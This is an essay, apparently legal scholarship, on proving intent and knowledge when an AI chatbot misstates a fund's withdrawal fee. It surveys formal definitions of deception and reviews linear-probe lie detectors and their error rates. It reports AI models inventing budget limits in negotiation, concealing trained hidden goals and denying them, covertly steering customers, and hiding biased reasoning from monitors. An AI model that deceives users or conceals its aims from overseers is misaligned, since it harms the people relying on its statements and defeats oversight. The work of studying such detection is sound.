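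A system *directly* intends a result when it meets four conditions:

- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, its action could cause the result;
- the result was its aim.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still kills intentionally if the bullet hits.

*Means-end* intent covers the necessary steps toward a goal. Ashton gives the example of a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. An English court held that the defendant had intended to corrupt a public official. This definition is probably the most useful one for false statements, because few speakers want to create a false belief for its own sake. If the fund's chatbot aims to get the customer to make a withdrawal, and she will do so only if she thinks withdrawing is free, then the chatbot also intends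 her to think so.

*Oblique* intent covers side effects that the system regards as almost certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers but knows they will die if it explodes. In Ashton's version, the bomb is unreliable and might not explode, so planting it no longer makes the deaths almost certain. They are still almost certain if his plan succeeds, and Ashton counts that as enough for oblique intent.

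The weak point is the fourth condition for direct intent, which requires the system to aim at the result. Ashton allows a court to infer this aim if the system had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. The defence of this rule is that courts already reason this way about someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But under this rule, a dental patient also aims at the pain of an extraction, since staying at home would have avoided it, and Ashton elsewhere treats that pain as a side effect. The fund's chatbot could always have answered "4%", so under this rule it intended the mistaken withdrawal if it foresaw one. When aim is inferred this way, requiring it adds almost nothing to requiring knowledge and foresight.

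### Deception in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2023, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small examples. The setting is a structural causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect facts that nobody chooses, decisions that each agent makes, and utilities, the scores that each agent tries to maximise. Let S be the speaker, T the target, Dᵀ the target's decision and φ a proposition. S deceives T about φ if

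1. S intentionally causes Dᵀ;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A speaker deceives a target if the speaker acts in order to bring about the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the speaker does not share. Belief here is defined by behaviour, so an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this "acceptance" to avoid any claim about minds.

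Intention depends on what the agent would have done if it could have had the outcome for free. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would not bother, so growth is what she intends. Formally, let π be the policy the agent followed, π′ an alternative policy, U the agent's total utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intentionally caused Y if

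E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values π would have produced],

where E is the expected value. Y must also be as small as possible, which keeps out side effects. (The full definition holds Y fixed only in the particular circumstances where the agent meant to bring it about, so an agent gets no credit for luck.) If the alternative is at least as good once the agent is sure of Y, then getting Y was the reason for choosing π.

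Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender, who is strong 90% of the time, can defend or retreat. An attacker sees the choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak defender is retreating. A weak defender that retreats is attacked and scores 1, while one that bluffs by defending avoids an attack and scores 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender could retreat and score 3, so the bluff is a means of preventing the attack. The bluff also leaves the attacker with the false belief that the defender is strong, which the defender does not share, so the definition classes it as deception.

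The same calculation can apply to the fund's chatbot. Suppose that training gave it 2 points whenever a customer withdrew, because the fund collects a fee, and 1 point for an accurate answer. Saying "free" leads the customer to withdraw and scores 2, while saying "4%" leads her to stay and scores 1. If she were going to withdraw whatever it said, "4%" would score 3 and "free" would still score 2, so a chatbot that says "free" intentionally causes the withdrawal. If it also represented the charge, as in Variant A, it deceived her.

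Suppose instead that the 2 points came from a high customer rating, and that customers rate good news highly. Guaranteeing the withdrawal would no longer raise the score for "4%", which would still be 1. Guaranteeing the high rating would raise it, so the chatbot intended to get the rating. It has still deceived the customer under the definition, since the rating is also her decision, but her $2,000 loss is a side effect. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that this will destroy Alice's car but not intending it to. A court that accepted oblique intent could still find that the chatbot intended the customer to act on its answer, if the chatbot had treated her withdrawal as practically certain. The two definitions give different results in this second case, which is the more realistic one because many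 chatbots learn from human approval.

The requirement that the speaker not believe φ is easier to meet than it looks. A chatbot that says "free" whatever the price list contains is not responding to the truth, so on the behavioural definition it has no belief about the charge and meets the requirement. The unsure chatbot in Variant C also meets it. Starace and colleagues say that their version of the definition excludes hallucinations, but when a chatbot does not believe what it says, only the requirement of an aim could exclude them. In Variant D the chatbot read the old price list and would have answered differently if it had read a current one. It therefore believed what it said, and its answer was not deceptive, whatever its aim.

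Some researchers would define deception without requiring an aim to mislead. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by its effects, as signals that systematically induce false beliefs and alter the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This makes deception easier to measure, which helps in predicting harm. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains that such a definition loses the distinction between two kinds of falsehood. A model may repeat a common misconception because its training made the false sentence probable, or it may favour a falsehood because of its expected misleading effect. Both mislead a customer equally, but only the second could amount to fraud.

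### Trying the test on a real model

Because nobody can read a language model's utilities off a diagram, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They show that this version gives the same results as the original definition if the system always does what is best for its goals, however its circumstances change, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

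One of their examples is a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ran on to the end anyway. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it was not trying to do that. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that the first answer was aimed at getting the user help. In another trial, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word and then stopped, but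 it did not stop when the user said "apple".

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to the text's subject, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the sentence changed more than the outcome they meant to hold fixed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that context easily changes a model's beliefs and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

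An investigator could ask the fund's chatbot the same question again, adding "I have already withdrawn everything." If the answer changed from "free" to "4%", that would be evidence that the false answer had been a way of getting the user to withdraw. But the added sentence might also have made the chatbot look up charges, so the investigator would need to try many wordings, including some that mention withdrawals without saying that the user has already made one.

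### Measuring degrees of intent

The tests so far give a yes or a no. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how strongly conduct points towards an outcome. They calculate the probability of the outcome under the agent's actual policy, P, under the best available policy for producing it, Pmax, and under the worst, Pmin. Two quantities follow:

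scope of agency: σ = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient: ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope shows how much the agent could affect the outcome, and the quotient shows how close the agent came to doing everything it could to produce that outcome. Whoever applies the method sets the thresholds in advance. A high quotient is evidence of intentional behaviour and a low one is evidence against it, but only if the scope is large enough. Otherwise the method generates similar scenarios and averages over them. If a car hit a pedestrian, these might include scenarios where the car was slower or the pedestrian was visible earlier. In a case study, the method could distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the same measures as a way to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

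Suppose that the best policy for getting the fund's customer to withdraw would succeed 80% of the time, the worst 20%, and the chatbot's own 74%. The scope is 0.6 and the quotient 0.9, which looks bad for the fund. If the customer has nearly decided to leave, the best and worst policies might succeed 98% and 95% of the time, and nobody could conclude much from the 3-point gap. These probabilities would be hard to estimate because that requires a model of how customers react to every answer, and their reactions are less predictable than braking distances. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow cars, and someone would have to decide whether to exclude chatbots that refuse to discuss charges.

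The larger problem is that the honest chatbot in Variant D could also score 0.9, because the quotient measures how well conduct serves an outcome, and an honest mistake can serve it just as effectively as a lie.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring a whole system, rather than a particular act, for functional intentionality. It defines this as a profile of behaviour with five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting tasks unprompted), temporal commitment and coherence. Evaluators score each dimension from 0 to 4 and average the scores. An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, and an average of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts averages about 3.0, which is level 3. Memory, planning depth and access to tools all affect the score, so developers can lower it by design.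 Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase as the score rises.

The paper proposing the index says that nobody has yet validated it and warns that systems might behave differently under evaluation. The index also measures the wrong thing for a fraud claim. A level 4 system can make an innocent mistake, and a simple chatbot that answers one question at a time could score low and still have a learned tendency to hide charges. The score could help a regulator decide which systems to watch, but it reveals little about why a system made a particular statement.

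### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (May 2026) that much of this effort looks for the wrong thing. In their view, courts use legal intent to decide which promises bind, who deserves blame and which conduct calls for stricter duties, and it has never been a description of someone's inner life. Courts already attribute intent to corporations for these purposes, although corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore think a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional is justified for a particular legal purpose. They would leave responsibility with people and companies rather than make the system a legal person, and they reject criminal guilt for machines because punishment presupposes someone whom others can meaningfully blame.

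They support the theory with two experiments. In the first, they asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with missing software, denied permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials, varying the order and severity of the failures. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal and almost never simply retried a failed command. It finished most often under the harshest conditions, apparently because small fixes could not work and it had to start again with a new approach, such as another programming language.

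The second experiment is closer to fraud. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions without a script. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. Gervais and Nay report that the agents consistently misrepresented their positions, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions, although nobody had told them to bluff. An agent that announces a budget ceiling when it has no budget also lacks the basis that its statement implies, which is the third limb of section 526.

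From this they derive five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it pursues a goal persistently around obstacles;
- whether its design induces people to rely on it;
- how opaque its workings are;
- how risky the setting is, with finance, healthcare and children among their examples.

A system might pass the threshold for a civil claim and fail it for a crime, which Gervais and Nay regard as a strength.

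Only initiative and persistence are evidence of what a system was trying to do, and the other factors are reasons for making somebody pay. This fits the theory but causes a problem in misrepresentation cases. The chatbot in Variant D invites reliance, works in ways that nobody can fully explain and advises on money, so it could score highly on those three factors even though it made an honest mistake, which *Derry* distinguishes from fraud.

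Gervais and Nay concede that the experiments took place in controlled environments, tested only some aspects of autonomy, and do not represent all systems. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, generated and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

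### Competence or a guilty mind

One can accept all of these results and still object that they show only competence. An agent can get a server running despite sabotage without being dishonest. Even the invented budget ceilings may be imitation, since accounts of human bargaining are full of them and a model that has learned to continue such text may produce one because it is what usually comes next. Gervais and Nay did not fix the result of the negotiation in advance to see whether the bluffing stopped, so their experiment cannot distinguish imitation from an intent to deceive.

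Gervais and Nay argue that courts infer human intent from outward evidence too. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court required criminal intent for the theft of government property, but expected juries to infer it from the circumstances. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who reminded jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look inside, so they had to go by what he did and said. Gervais and Nay argue that if persistence and changes of tactics count against a human defendant, a court cannot dismiss them as meaningless in a machine.

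This is a good answer to anyone who demands direct proof of a mental state, since courts have never required it for human defendants. It defends the inference itself less well. Jurors can infer purpose from a person's conduct because they are people too and know why someone might invent a budget ceiling. Ashton points out that they probably lose this ability when they judge algorithms, which come in many designs and may not share any human common sense. The same words are therefore weaker evidence of purpose when they come from a model, at least until someone has ruled out imitation.

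The word "guilty" also makes the objection sound stronger than it is in a civil case. A customer who sues over $2,000 does not need to show that a chatbot is wicked, and Lord Herschell also treated motive as irrelevant. On a functional view of intent, she needs evidence that the answer was a means of getting her to act. The court has an advantage over the jurors in the English case, because an expert can run the same chatbot thousands of times. If it writes "free" even to people who have no money in the fund, the most likely explanation is a faulty pattern learned in training. If it gives the true figure to everyone except customers who are still deciding whether to withdraw, that is better evidence of purpose than most courts get about a person.

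## Reading a model's internal representations as evidence of knowledge

An expert who runs the fund's chatbot thousands of times can study only its answers. In Variant A, researchers have also looked inside the model and found evidence that it represented the 4% fee while generating "withdrawals are free". The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers' instrument measures and how often it is wrong.

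### How a linear probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every fragment of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The most common tool for reading them is the linear probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting things into two classes, applied to the activations at a single layer and a single fragment.

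To build one, researchers collect statements and label each as a lie (1) or honest (0). They run the statements through the model and record the activations, x, for each. A computer then searches for a list of weights, w, with one weight per activation, and a constant, b, so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold, and the probe flags any new statement that scores above it. Take two invented activations, x = (2, −1), with weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. A threshold of 0.8 would flag that statement and a threshold of 0.9 would not.

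The probe's formula gets its meaning only from the labels on the training statements, and the computer will use any pattern that separates the lies from the honest statements. If the lies happened to be shorter, the probe might be measuring length rather than belief.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance as its AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold chosen for use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents working under pressure, and the probe's AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that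 flagged 1%.

### From false statements to lies

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) showed that a classifier trained on a model's activations could predict whether a statement was true or false, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) recounts. This is a smaller result than the title suggests, because a model can process a false sentence without asserting it.

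Levinstein and Herrmann answered with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which reported the drop in accuracy on negated sentences. *Beyond Liars' Bench* explains how this can happen. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar internal activity, so a probe meant to detect lying may detect negation instead. This would matter in the fund's case, since "there is no charge" is the most natural way to deny a fee.

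It was also unclear what a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer meant. Some researchers took it as a sign that the model was lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) sorted such disagreements into three classes, which it called confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In many cases the probe did better only because it was better calibrated on answers the model was unsure about. In others, the probe was more accurate on some questions and the model's answers were more accurate on others. A lawyer who showed that the probe read "fee" while the chatbot wrote "free" would therefore still have to rule out these two innocent explanations.

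Researchers later built probes to detect dishonesty itself. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed a model to be either honest or dishonest, gave it the same factual statements under both instructions, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. The code took the 99th percentile of scores for individual fragments, when it should have averaged the scores within each reply first. After the correction, the catch rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A competent cross-examiner would raise this discrepancy, since the model and the lies were the same in both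 calculations.

### Lies that nobody ordered

Most tests of these detectors use lies that researchers instructed a model to tell. Cooney and colleagues, for example, instructed 31 models to give wrong answers to trivia questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One had learned that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

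The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies, so guessing gives 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median score fell from 0.85 on lies the models were instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. The score of a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

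*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its detector separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished deception that arose without an instruction. The overall score could easily hide this, because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test set for the larger of two models were spontaneous. A detector could have missed all 122 and still caught 96% of the deceptive answers. Detecting instructed deception is also less useful to a court, because if the fund instructed its chatbot to deny the fee, the customer's lawyers can produce the instruction and have little need of a probe.

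Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI report much better results, which they attribute to larger and more varied training data. Their set contains 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half include what they call a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Most of the falsehoods contradict a fact given earlier in the same conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text. In one test, two models deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one has it. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, but a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995.

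Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues' project, so the improvement is real. But a much less demanding method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying. This method uses only the probabilities of possible replies, but it depends on the model's ability to report on itself. Cooney and colleagues found that the widely used model Llama 3.3 70B gave answers admitting to hidden traits it did not have on up to 20% of the relevant questions.

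A test on political censorship comes closer to commercial misstatement. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects, and the probes separated their false answers from their truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The researchers kept only answers that an AI judge had scored above 90 or below 10 for falsehood, on a scale from 0 to 100. This excluded answers that distort the facts only slightly, which is how a cautious company would probably mislead its customers.

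All of these studies depend on first deciding which statements were lies, and that requires a view about what the model believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: clear evidence in the conversation, the model's answer when it has no incentive to lie, and training that the model could not have mastered without learning the fact. Courts already use each of these to infer what people knew. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A probe therefore extends ordinary circumstantial reasoning to cases where the circumstances are harder to see, and any mistakes in that reasoning carry over into the probe's results.

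### Truth, belief and other people's beliefs

A probe that reacts to "withdrawals are free" might be tracking whether the statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, or whether the model represents somebody else as believing it. Only the second bears directly on knowledge. In Variant A, the statement is false, the model represents it as false, and the customer believes it. In Variant D, the statement is also false, but the model takes it to be true because it read the old price list. A probe for the model's belief should classify the statement as false in A and true in D. A probe for truth might classify it as false in both, if the current fee was somewhere in the model's training text. A probe that tracked the customer's belief would classify it as true in both.

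Telling these apart requires test cases in which they differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents several. In one, the model plays a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Some earlier probes were unaffected by this and rated answers perfectly. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, trained on role-play scenarios, scored only 0.640, which suggests that it was partly measuring Nora's beliefs.

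Obedience was a bigger problem. The researchers asked a model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", the correct sum in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", an incorrect sum in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the correct answer as the lie. (The exception had given reversed results on other tests.) This is probably because models learn in training both to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually go together. If the fund had told its chatbot never to mention charges, "Withdrawals are free" would be an obedient answer. A probe that confused obedience with honesty would then rate it as honest, even though the fund had arranged the lie.

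Role-play had a similar effect. The researchers had models answer questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the opening instructions alone revealed which answers were false, so the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions. The Goldowsky-Dill probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included examples in which the instructions demand a wrong answer. It stayed above 0.900 in both conditions on all three models. They expect that other confusions remain to be found.

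The two 2026 studies also differ on how a probe should treat a model that is playing a character. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, whatever the character believes, because the falsehood can harm users either way. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. At the same threshold, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the character who serves free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. The test in *Derry* is what the speaker believed, so a court would have to decide who the speaker was before choosing an expert whose probe was built on the same assumption.

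*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that conceals harmful aims with one that has learned to justify them. Probes for deceptive intent detected the first and largely missed the second. A safety engineer needs to detect both, but some of these misses would be the right result in a fraud case. If the second model sincerely represents its conduct as justified, it resembles a person with an honest but unreasonable belief, whom *Derry* protects. The worry for a court is a model that rationalises only enough to change the probe's reading. In this study, the model's own rationalisations evaded the probe, while text with the same meaning from another source did not.

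False alarms matter as much as misses. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two Goldowsky-Dill probes on replies that were false but honest in context, such as sarcasm, recitation and translation, and both raised false alarms. They argue that a correlation between activations and lies is not evidence of what caused the lie, and that researchers who make a causal claim should test it by changing the model's internals and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. For the fund, this would mean Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use, in which changing the internal tag for the fee should change what the chatbot tells customers.

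A model may also have no single internal signal of deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly removed the pattern their probe had found and trained a new probe. They found about 20 separate patterns that encoded deception in a small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Opposing experts could therefore each build a credible probe and disagree about whether the same sentence was deceptive.

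### The comparison with brain scans

Researchers have looked for similar evidence of knowledge in people's brains. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes an experiment on whether the criminal law's distinction between knowing and reckless conduct matches a difference in the brain. Forty people each made 125 decisions about whether to carry a briefcase across an imaginary border while a scanner tracked blood oxygen in their brains. A picture showed them between one and five cases, exactly one of which held contraband. Participants who chose to carry a case knew it held contraband if it was the only one, and took a risk that it did if there were several. A second picture showed how many of ten border tunnels had guards.

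The researchers trained an algorithm on the scans of 39 people, tested it on the fortieth, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. When people saw the guards first, the algorithm identified their mental state correctly 71% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with earlier studies in which mock jurors, even when given definitions, confused knowing and reckless conduct about half the time under some conditions. When people saw the briefcases first, the algorithm was right only 32.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. The method's success therefore depended on the order of two pictures, which has no bearing on whether someone knows what is in a briefcase. The probes that failed when researchers placed the same answers after different instructions had much the same weakness.

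Jones and colleagues say that their result matters for legal policy, not for judging individual defendants. A scan shows a person's mental state in the scanner, and nobody can scan a defendant's brain as it was on the day of the offence. This problem is easier to address with a language model, because an expert can rerun the original conversation. The measurement is also more direct. A probe reads the numbers that the model used, whereas researchers using a brain scanner must infer the activity of more than 600,000 neurons at a time from changes in blood oxygen.

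The human study also has an advantage, because its grounds for saying that the subjects knew were simple. They had seen the picture of a single briefcase and understood the rules, although Jones and colleagues concede that they could not be certain the subjects knew. The study also tried to separate knowledge from recklessness, whereas the probe experiments separate lies from honest answers. None of the probe experiments shows a court whether a model that wrote "free" was sure of the fee or merely aware that there might be one.

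### How much a flag proves

Suppose that a probe catches 95% of knowing falsehoods, and that 20% of the false statements a chatbot makes are knowing. Both figures are assumptions. The customer has already shown that "withdrawals are free" was false, and the probe flags it. If f is the share of honest mistakes that the probe also flags, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this statement was knowing:

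P(knowing, given a flag) = (0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + f × 0.80)

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 96% of the false statements the probe flags were made knowingly. If honest mistakes trigger the probe 20% of the time, the share falls to 54%. The table gives the numbers for 2,000 false statements and adds a chatbot that makes only 5% of its false statements knowingly.

| Knowing share of false statements | False alarms on honest mistakes | Knowing falsehoods flagged | Honest mistakes flagged | Chance that a flagged statement was knowing |
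|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 380 | 16 | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 380 | 320 | 54% |
| 5% | 1% | 95 | 19 | 83% |
| 5% | 20% | 95 | 380 | 20% |

English civil courts, even in fraud cases, ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and American courts use the same standard for private securities fraud claims. A 54% probability literally meets that standard, but a court that relied on such flags alone would wrongly find fraud in 46 cases out of 100. Many American states require "clear and convincing" evidence of common-law fraud, and a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice to a similar standard. That phrase has no fixed percentage, but if a judge took it to mean 75%, the probe could flag no more than about 8% of honest mistakes, again assuming that 20% of false statements are knowing.

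The studies do not show which row of the table applies. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on replies to ordinary requests, and *AgentDecept* used neutral turns. A false-alarm rate of 1% on such text is a poor guide to the rate on honest mistakes, where the model is often unsure or has little information. Honest mistakes are also largely missing from the tests. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, and Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia that the model could answer, because both needed to know that a false answer contradicted something the model knew. As a result, the experiments mostly test whether a probe can distinguish a lie from a correct answer, while a court in a fraud case must distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. A useful next experiment would give a model outdated price lists and count how many of its good-faith errors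 the probe flagged.

A weak probe could still help a customer who has other evidence. In the second row, a flag is 4.75 times as likely after a knowing falsehood as after an honest mistake (95% divided by 20%). If transcripts and documents had already led the judge to put the chance of a knowing falsehood at 40%, a flag would raise it to 76%, provided that the probe's errors were unrelated to weaknesses in the other evidence. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support claims about belief at confidence levels such as 95%, from a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several. They think the strong hope is far out of reach and the weak one is plausible. The weak hope is the relevant one for civil cases because they are usually won on an accumulation of evidence.

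The defence would also want to use the probe, but the absence of a flag can be very weak evidence that a false statement was an honest mistake. If the stricter *AgentDecept* setting applied to the fund's chatbot, the probe would flag 18.9% of knowing falsehoods and 1% of honest mistakes. If the probe didn't flag a statement, the chance that it was a knowing falsehood would fall only from 20% to 17%.

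### Whether written reasoning is better evidence

If the fund's chatbot had written "there is a 4% charge, but the customer is more likely to withdraw if I say it is free" in its reasoning before it answered, the customer's lawyers could quote that sentence in court without having to explain what an activation is. The sentence would resemble the executives' emails in *Supervalu*.

In Cooney and colleagues' experiments, the best detector was another AI model that read the reasoning and scored each reply from 0 to 10 for lying. On the 13 models trained to conceal something, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, while no other detector exceeded 0.65. Cooney and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured this detector because, to be sure that a model was lying, they kept only conversations in which its reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The detector was also of little use with models that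 do not write out their reasoning. On instructed lies, it scored 0.98 or more for several recent models but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues call written reasoning fragile, because developers have several times accidentally rewarded or penalised it during training, and because models are getting better at hard tasks without writing anything down. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes an experiment in which such penalties changed what a model wrote but not what it did. Researchers trained the model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Similarly, if a developer penalised every mention of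 hiding a fee, a chatbot might still hide the fee without mentioning it. The paper, from Google DeepMind, accepts labels drawn from written reasoning as sound for current models but expresses doubt that this will last.

An explicit admission in the reasoning is better evidence than a probe's score. It concerns the particular sentence in dispute, it needs no threshold, and both sides can argue about what it means, though one may well argue that the model was playing a part. The lack of an admission is much weaker evidence of innocence, and activations could add something in those cases. Reasoning and activations can also be used together. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning in the text that two families of models processed, their probes became more accurate on questions where a hint had pushed the model away from its own answer.

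### Who can look inside, and at which version

The customer has a screenshot. If the fund rents the model from a developer, the fund has the conversation logs and its own instructions, while the developer has the weights. Nobody can run a probe without the weights or the activations, so the developer controls the evidence about what the chatbot represented, and it may prefer not to find out. Outsiders sometimes probe a different model instead. *AgentDecept* studied agents running on Google's Gemini by replaying their transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probing that model. This can detect suspicious text, but it doesn't show what Gemini represented.

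Under American procedure, a party can request the testing of electronically stored information, and can use a subpoena to request it from a developer that is not a party to the case. The developer would probably object that its weights are a trade secret, and a judge could respond by appointing a neutral expert or restricting who saw the results. Cost is another obstacle. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses lie detection as a case study and trains and tests its probes on more than 5,000 labelled transcripts for each model. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model they examined. A customer who has lost $2,000 will not pay for this work, although a regulator or a group of investors might.

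The expert also has to test the right version of the model. Developers often retrain and replace models, so the one that answers customers at the time of trial may not be the one that wrote "free". Some evidence suggests that small differences between versions are tolerable. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* compared a probe that read the original model's activations with one trained and tested on the activations of the model after further training. Both probes missed the same share of deception, within the margin of error, but the comparison covered only one kind of training on two Llama models. Even a change of format needs checking. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain sentences and had to confirm that it still worked on chat messages, where its AUROC was 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another.

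An expert also needs the text the model was given, not just its weights. In the Bird Labs experiment, one line saying whether the customer was a business or a free user determined whether the probe flagged the denial. An expert who tested the fund's chatbot without the fund's own instructions, or with the new price list in place of the old one, would be testing it under different conditions, and the probe could give a different result. The written reasoning can also be missing, because some chat systems delete earlier reasoning from the conversation by default.

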